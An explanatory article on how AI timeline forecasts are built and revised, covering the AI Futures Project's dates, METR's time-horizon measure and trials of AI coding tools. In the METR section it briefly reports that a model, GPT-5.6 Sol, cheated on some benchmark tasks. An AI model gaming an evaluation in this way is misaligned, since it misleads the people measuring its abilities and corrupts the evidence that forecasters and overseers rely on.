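# Have AI timelines lengthened? How forecasters revise their dates for transformative AI

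## What a timeline forecast says, and what it means for one to lengthen

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at a leading AI company or matching the best human experts at almost any intellectual work. Timelines are called "short" if the forecaster expects this within a few years and "long" if the forecaster expects it in several decades. Lengthening a timeline means moving the date later. The dates matter mainly for planning. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that most plans need to produce results before AI begins to transform society, because events after that point will probably disrupt them.

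Many of the best-known dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company whose coding agents speed up AI research during 2027, until AI surpasses humans. The public came to associate the forecast with the year in its title, but that year was a poor summary of what the authors believed, because a careful forecast gives more than a single date.

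### A forecast is a spread of dates

Nobody knows when a given kind of AI will arrive, so a forecaster spreads 100 percentage points of probability over all the years in which it might. In the invented example below, the middle column shows a forecast made at the start of 2026. The right-hand column shows the same forecast a year later, if the AI has not arrived and the forecaster has learned nothing else.

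| Year of arrival | Chance, at the start of 2026 | Chance, at the start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | none |
| 2027 | 20% | 22.2% |
| 2028 | 15% | 16.7% |
| 2029 | 10% | 11.1% |
| 2030 | 8% | 8.9% |
| Later | 37% | 41.1% |

The single most likely year, or mode, is 2027 (the 37% for "later" is spread thinly over many decades). The median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. Adding up the middle column gives 10% by the end of 2026, 30% by the end of 2027, 45% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2029, so the median falls in the middle of 2029. A headline could therefore accurately summarize the same forecast as either 2027 or 2029.

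The median is later than the peak because the distribution is skewed. Transformative AI cannot arrive before today, but it could arrive very late, which gives the distribution a long tail of late dates. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland, a forecaster in the group, gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His median is five years after his 10% date but more than fifty years before his 90% date.

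Kokotajlo's forecasts have the same shape. Scott Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that when Kokotajlo and his co-authors published their scenario, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2027 but his median was 2028. Others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts was 2028, though he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord, who discusses that forecast, thinks any single number misrepresents it, because most people who hear "four years" take it to mean between three and five.

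Ord also suspects that a good deal of disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. Under the invented forecast above, two people would both be right if one warned of a 30% chance of arrival within two years and the other replied that arrival that soon was unlikely.

Forecasters who use a computer model run it thousands of times with different assumptions and take the median of the results. They can also run it once with every assumption at its middle value, which sometimes gives a considerably different date. Most then adjust the output for whatever they think the model leaves out. The AI Futures Project calls the result an all-things-considered forecast. Lifland's model put full automation of coding in late 2030, and he moved the date to mid-2032, mainly to allow for errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

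### What the AI has to be able to do

A forecast date means little unless the reader knows which threshold it refers to. The most familiar threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything a person can. Definitions of AGI vary so much that the AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term with narrower ones in its forecasts.

The nearest of these is the Automated Coder (AC). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's model uses a stricter test. The AI must keep the work going without any human coders, using 5% of the company's computing power, as fast as human coders would without AI.

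Coding is only part of AI research. Researchers also have to choose directions, select experiments and learn from them, a skill the group calls research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has this skill as well as coding ability. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say this milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

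Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work, including AI research. In the model, such a system could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The model's higher threshold, artificial superintelligence (ASI), is reached when the gap between the AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

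The same forecaster will give different dates for different thresholds. At the turn of 2026, Lifland's median was mid-2032 for AC and January 2035 for TED-AI. These dates can also move independently. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that evidence of AI speeding up AI research is relevant to SAR but has little bearing on how soon TED-AI would follow, since that later step may depend on collecting data in fields where AI companies have little of it. A reader who accepts this could move their SAR date years earlier without changing their TED-AI date.

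Outside the AI Futures Project the definitions spread further. These are median dates that Ord and the AI Futures Project report, as they stood in early 2026 or before:

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI learns on the job as well as a human, for any white-collar work | 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
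| Ege Erdil, researcher | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
| AI academics, 2023 survey | Unaided machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| The same academics | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

Patel's and Ord's dates are six years apart, but one person could hold both, because an AI that picks up office work as a new employee does may still be far from able to seize control of the world. The survey's two answers, which are 69 years apart, are harder to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task ought to be able to do every occupation. The gap suggests that the academics were responding to the wording.

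Some thresholds concern an AI's effects on the world rather than its capabilities. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes between the time until an AI has some capability, the time until it has an impact in the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The delay between capability and impact may be long. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who still has to apply for entry-level jobs, and guesses that reaching senior-level competence could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

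Forecasters also have to make a vague threshold precise before they can put a probability on it. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the phrase precisely, then gave that version about a 6% chance. Comparisons across many forecasters usually loosen the definitions instead. In *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch plotted fifteen sets of predictions under one definition and conceded that this was a bit of a stretch for some of the forecasters.

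### What happens when a year passes

The right-hand column of the invented forecast shows how a date can move later without any bad news. When 2026 ends without the AI, the forecaster removes the 10 points for that year and scales the other 90 up to 100. The years 2027 to 2029 held 45 points in total, which is half of the remaining 90, so the median is now the end of 2029, half a year later than before. The forecaster is no more pessimistic about AI, because the original forecast already gave a 90% chance that 2026 would end without it.

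The median wait has still become shorter, from three and a half years at the start of 2026 to three years at the start of 2027. If 2027 also passes without transformative AI, 70 points of the original probability remain, and half of that is 35. The years 2028 to 2030 hold only 33, so the median falls after the end of 2030. It has then moved by more than a year in a single year, and the wait has grown slightly. This happens because the forecast has a long tail, so once the likeliest years have passed, the distant ones make up more of the remaining probability.

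If a year passes without transformative AI, that alone would push a forecaster's median date back. A forecaster whose median stays the same over that year has therefore, in effect, moved towards earlier arrival.

The size of the effect depends on the probability the forecaster gave to the year that passed. In December 2025 Kokotajlo put about 9% on dramatic developments by the end of 2026, close to the 10% in the example. He also gave roughly 9% to each year around his median, so if 2026 passed without such developments, his median would move about half a year later. When a median moves two or three years later within a single year, the shift needs some other explanation.

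### Four changes that all go by the name of lengthening

The simplest kind of lengthening is a later calendar date. Journalists usually report this kind, but as the example shows, it may reflect only the passage of time.

A forecaster may also come to expect a longer wait, counted from the day of the forecast. The forecast date can move later even as the wait gets shorter. Kokotajlo wrote in November 2020 that he saw a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030, and in January 2026 his median for TED-AI was December 2030. The thresholds are not identical, but in five years the date barely moved while the wait roughly halved. The meaning of "short" has also shifted. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that "short" timelines once meant 10 to 20 years, about what many proponents of "long" timelines expect now.

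The definition of a milestone can also change. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project's headline threshold for coding was the superhuman coder, which its *Timelines Forecast* required to work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The group has since replaced it with AC, which requires much less efficiency. It also relaxed its definition of SAR, dropping a requirement that the AI match researchers who were both 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. An easier milestone has an earlier date, so comparing an old superhuman-coder date with a new AC date understates how far the forecast has lengthened.

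Finally, forecasters can change the model. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its median forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, and the group attributed more of the shift to better modelling than to new evidence about AI. One flaw in the old model was that it did not properly account for diminishing returns, the tendency of each improvement in software to require more research than the last. Such a correction is a good reason to prefer the new date, but it does not mean that AI progress has slowed.

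### Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown

A date can also depend on people's choices, such as whether governments restrict AI development or companies agree to pause it. A forecast of when AI *will* arrive has to account for these choices, but a forecast of when it *could* arrive does not. Ord lists confusing the two as a common mistake in this field.

The difference can be large. If the invented forecast assumes no slowdown, adding a one-in-five chance of a pause that rules out arrival before 2031 cuts every probability up to the end of 2030 by a fifth. The running total for that date drops from 63% to just over 50%, and the median moves from mid-2029 to the end of 2030, even though the forecaster's opinion of the technology hasn't changed.

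In August 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical delays. Its documentation implied that they did, but in practice its members had given the question little thought, and some were assuming the opposite. Since then, they have based all their dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They considered this more informative than guessing the odds of various degrees of slowdown.

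The condition suits a group that campaigns for a slowdown, since its forecasts would otherwise have to account for the chance that the campaign succeeds. It has two drawbacks. If companies do pause, the forecast becomes very hard to score, because nobody will see what would have happened without the pause. And if an author's earlier forecasts allowed for delays, adding the condition makes the new dates somewhat earlier even if nothing else has changed.

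### The headlines of January and November 2026

In January 2026 newspapers reported that timelines had lengthened. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a version of a Guardian story, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline, and The Independent quoted him as now saying "around 2030". The AI Futures Project objected to the coverage in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Several outlets had compared the mode of its old forecast with the new model's output with median parameters, and had credited Kokotajlo with results that came from Lifland's settings. They were still right that his timeline had lengthened, since his median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

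On 10 November 2026 the same group published an update with the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". All its authors now thought SAR likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Within days the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reported that a former OpenAI researcher had changed his forecast and that a superhuman AI researcher might arrive the next year. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, wrote in the American defence publication Defense One that superintelligent AI might also arrive the next year. The two sets of headlines appeared ten months apart, and much of the news in both came from Kokotajlo and his colleagues.

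## METR's time horizon, the measurement forecasters have reacted to most

Forecasters who revise their dates usually cite evidence about how fast AI is improving, and since March 2025 that evidence has most often been a chart from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. *AI 2027*, for instance, extrapolated the chart to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive.

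The chart plots each model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the task is, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for two hours.

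### How METR builds the measure

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script, take a person a few seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster. Software scores every answer.

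To find out how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt does not distort much. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, METR's researchers estimated the length themselves.

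Each AI model then attempts every task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and METR chooses *h* and *β* for each model so that the curve best fits the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). A model with an *h* of two hours and a *β* of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes and a one-in-five chance of completing an eight-hour task. In the first study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

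A 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours on METR's first set of tasks. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend since 2019

METR published its first results in March 2025 and later added newer models. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues noted that o3 was above the long-run trend, which might mean growth had sped up in 2024.

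Results from later models supported that suspicion. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the measure. It expanded the set to 228 tasks, raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and tested 14 models again. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024.

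Some of that acceleration came from the change in tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the horizon of the later GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, but considers the new set better overall.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
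| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, had expected a horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026. The other rows are the January estimates. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had made the curves too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of recent models, which lowered those horizons by up to 20%. Only the Opus 4.6 figure includes this correction, so the last jump in the table was, if anything, slightly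 larger than it looks.

### Why the recent figures are so uncertain

The interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to test the model. Of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five, and no task was longer than 30 hours. Cotra counted 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours and found that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Once a model passes most of the hardest tasks in a test, its score gives little idea of how much more it can do. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated.

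The human times are also rough. METR (2026) analyzed its own method and found that about 80% of individual timed attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fell within a factor of four. Some tasks rank among the longest partly because their lengths were overestimated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their ratings. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

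The choice of curve also affects the estimate, and can make a model's horizon fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person a few minutes. Such failures would be almost impossible under a steep curve, so the fitted curve is shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine.

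A few tasks can have just as large an effect. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out lowered the Opus 4.6 horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems.

By the middle of 2026, METR's test could no longer reliably measure the latest models. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* says that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. It also says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in June. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours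 if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

The growth rate is more reliable than any single model's horizon. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and real growth would be faster than the chart shows.

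Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this range between GPT-4 and early 2025, so the time horizon may have exaggerated progress in those years. This can't explain the growth since then, which has all been above 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

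### From 12 hours to a working year

A common way to turn the chart into a date is to pick a horizon that seems long enough and extend the line. If the target is a working year, about 2,000 hours, getting there from 12 hours requires a 167-fold increase, or about 7.4 doublings. Counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, the horizon would reach that target in May 2030 if it doubled every seven months, in July 2028 if it doubled every four months, and in November 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, which is METR's figure.

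The long-run trend and the recent one thus give dates almost two years apart, and a forecaster has to decide which to trust. The date also depends on the starting horizon, for which Opus 4.6 has an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With four-month doublings, starting from 66 hours gives September 2027, and starting from 5.3 hours gives December 2028. Requiring 80% reliability pushes the date to autumn 2029 at the same doubling rate, because the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was only a little over an hour, about 11 doublings short of a working year.

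Seven-month doublings imply a horizon of about 32 hours by December 2026, and four-month doublings imply about 68 hours. Both are above the 16-hour limit of the January 2026 task set, so measurements made with it can't show which doubling time is right.

### Whether each doubling takes less time than the last

An exponential trend assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Some forecasters expect later doublings to be quicker, which makes growth faster than exponential, or "superexponential". Even a mild version has a large effect. Here are the dates for a working year if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, an invented rate:

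| First doubling takes | All doublings equally long | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | May 2030 | March 2029 |
| 4 months | July 2028 | November 2027 |

The curves then diverge. If each doubling keeps taking 10% less time than the last, starting from four months, even infinitely many doublings take only 40 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029. An infinite horizon means only that the length of a task no longer affects the AI's chance of success.

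The argument for this shape is that long tasks require few skills that shorter ones do not. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from spring 2026, Greenblatt reasons that an AI general enough to notice its mistakes and recover from them can keep going, so each doubling should be easier than the last as AI approaches that point. Cotra reaches a similar conclusion from how people organise work. One person has to fix a small bug, because every step depends on the one before, but a team can divide a year's software project into pieces. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour pieces, and other agents can manage the division, they might make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

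The data are less clear. METR compared several curves on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date, but the comparison ends before most of the recent acceleration. Doubling times have since become shorter, which is consistent with either a superexponential trend or a single switch from a slower exponential to a faster one. Companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) during this period, but they can't keep expanding it at that rate once it takes up a large share of their computing power.

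In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Another user replied that the faster curve in *AI 2027*, a superexponential, required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. Opus 4.6 was still far below four hours in February 2026, even under the alternative curve fits that double its 80% horizon. That rules out the steep curve, but a gentler superexponential that bends upwards later would look much like an exponential so far.

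### Software that is easy to check, and ordinary company work

Greenblatt's main finding in spring 2026 was that the horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. He estimated that the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on large software projects that need no new ideas and whose results a computer can easily check. That is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of four, and he thought a factor well above 100 was possible.

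His explanation is that the AI can write a set of tests and then keep changing its program until the program passes them. The AI still makes poor decisions, but the tests catch many of them and it tries again. Companies can also train models on such tasks more easily, because the same automatic checks supply the reward.

Greenblatt tried this on two projects that he thought would take people three to 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing instructions and gave the AI some reminders along the way. It produced what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was of low quality. It did much worse on a hard AI research problem, even though those results were also easy to check, making between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. This was apparently because the model was bad at finding good ideas and deciding which ones to pursue.

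Greenblatt estimated that the horizon was two or three times shorter on ordinary tasks inside AI companies than on METR's set. OpenAI has since reported that its models did less well on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a story in MIT Technology Review.

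Greenblatt's factor of 20 is an informed guess based on his own experiments and a few demonstrations, such as a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. Its direction is easier to believe than its size. The estimate was one reason he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He did not raise it further partly because much of that research needs expensive experiments or good judgement, unlike the tasks AI does best.

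### No agreed horizon for full automation

The calculation above uses a working year as its target for convenience, and nobody has shown that this is the right target. Kwa and colleagues used one month of work, or 167 hours, and expected AI to reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If Cotra's 80 hours were enough, AI would reach the target in January 2027, assuming the horizon doubles every four months from Opus 4.6. Every tenfold increase in the required horizon adds about 13 months at that pace, or about 23 months if doublings take seven months.

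METR warns that even an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a day's work. The people it timed were new to each task, as a freelancer or new employee would be. METR found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of its own code to fix the same problems. If that ratio held generally, a job that METR rates at 12 hours would take an experienced insider roughly 40 minutes to two and a half hours. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

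Greenblatt's experiments suggest that a long horizon on tidy software tasks is weak evidence that AI can run a research programme. Forecasters who rely on METR's chart have to guess how much longer the horizon must be to make up for the missing context and judgement, and that guess can move their dates by years.

METR began testing some of this directly in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but the models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

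In one of the new tasks, models had to design an AI evaluation, which is METR's own line of work, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at evaluation design, and METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

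## Why several forecasters moved to later dates in 2025

The time horizons METR measures for AI models grew faster in 2025 than in earlier years, yet several forecasters moved their dates later. Some had expected even faster growth. Others doubted that success on METR's tasks would carry over to ordinary work.

Expectations were high at the start of 2025. OpenAI had introduced the first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. By the autumn, expectations had fallen. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, attributes this to disappointing research results and a growing gap between what AI could do in demonstrations and how much it changed most workplaces.

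Few of the people who shared this mood published figures from both before and after the change. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Nikola Jurkovic, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, did. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) lists Jurkovic's revision alongside Kokotajlo's median, which moved one year later. Dwarkesh Patel and Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who was part of OpenAI's early team, gave dates but no earlier figures.

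| Forecaster | What has to happen | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | AI fully automates AI research by the start of 2029 | 25% | about 15% |
| Greenblatt | The same, by the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |
| Jurkovic | AI can automate over 95% of the remote jobs of 2022 | median about 3 years away | about 4 years away |
| Patel | AI learns any white-collar job as well as a human does | no figure | 50% by 2032 |
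| Karpathy | AI agents can work like an employee or intern | no figure | about a decade |

Anthropic was an exception to the trend toward later dates. According to Redwood Research, it still expected AI on the level of Nobel Prize winners by early 2027. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt knew of no other AI company with an official forecast.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

In July 2025 METR published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of AI coding tools. METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

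Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. If it was, the programmer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

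The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), an uplift of 0.84x. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists a cut of 38%. The raw difference between tasks done with and without AI was 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for that.

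Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, and they reported that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up about their projects.

The trial measured how useful the tools of early 2025 were, which is quite different from the thresholds that forecasters put dates on. It was still relevant to the Automated Coder and later milestones, because many forecasts assume that AI will speed up AI research well before it can do the research alone. Much of the evidence that AI was already speeding up research came from programmers' own impressions, and the trial showed that such impressions could be wrong by about 40 percentage points.

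The trial also seemed to conflict with METR's own chart, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. The programmers' experience explains most of that conflict. They were regular maintainers, and given the gap METR had found between maintainers and contractors, a task that took them two hours might take a newcomer ten hours or more, far beyond the model's horizon. Forecasters who had already allowed for this had less reason to move to a later date.

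Jurkovic called the trial one of the most important results so far for his personal timelines and a big part of why his median moved from about three years away to about four. A larger move would be hard to justify from a trial of 16 people using one generation of tools. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well help on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon speed up the same programmers. One participant wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake.

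### The follow-up, and the programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). Across more than 800 tasks, AI cut the time taken by 18% for the returning programmers (an uplift of about 1.2x) and by 4% for the new ones (about 1.04x). Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning programmers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones.

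METR thinks the real effect was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing from the study. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made people more selective. Some participants ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

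Nobody knows how much these gaps matter. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), filled them with deliberately high values and calculated a speedup of about 20%, but did not present this as a best guess.

People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April. Depending on how METR phrased the question, the median respondent said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The median reported speedup was 3x. METR expects speedups to exceed gains in value because people also use AI for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing.

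Several findings give reason to discount these answers. METR's own employees, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave values of 10x or more on at least two questions. METR found public work by only two of them and is confident that both overstated the change. Respondents also estimated their uplift in March 2025 at 1.3x, around the time the first trial was measuring a slowdown, although the trial involved different people and a different type of work.

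The slowdown result was therefore out of date within about a year. The finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them has held up better, and it still limits how much forecasters can rely on self-reported uplift.

### GPT-5 and the leap that did not come

GPT-4 was so much better than GPT-3 that for more than two years people used "GPT-5" as shorthand for the next leap. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. New Scientist wrote that its modest gains suggested progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* describes this coverage and rebuts it. The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the release "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

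Measurements, however, did not show a slowdown. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, described the model as "somewhat above-trend". On METR's January 2026 task set, the step from o3 to GPT-5 corresponds to the time horizon doubling every four and a half months, though the uncertainty on both models' horizons is large. In November, using the older task set, METR estimated a horizon of two hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's next coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it also considered on trend.

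GPT-5 disappointed people partly because of its name. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* pointed out that GPT-5 was not a great leap over OpenAI's other recent models, and that nobody should have expected one. OpenAI had released the improvements since GPT-4 over several models, so the last step looked small.

GPT-5 was evidence about the general pace of progress, which affects the date of every threshold. How much forecasters should have revised their dates depended on what they had expected. Someone who was extending METR's trend had almost no reason to change their dates, but someone who was expecting a sudden jump had reason to move theirs later. Most press coverage gave neither a threshold nor a date, so readers can't tell how far the writers' forecasts moved or check later whether they were right.

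### Greenblatt's lower odds for 2029

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought a jump in AI progress was quite plausible because he saw reasonably good arguments that companies would get very fast progress out of reinforcement learning. That might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. He concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, and that part of the acceleration might be a one-off gain from o3. He later told a reader of the Redwood Research (2025) blog that his update "isn't mostly from GPT-5". The release was just a convenient time to write up what he had learned over the year.

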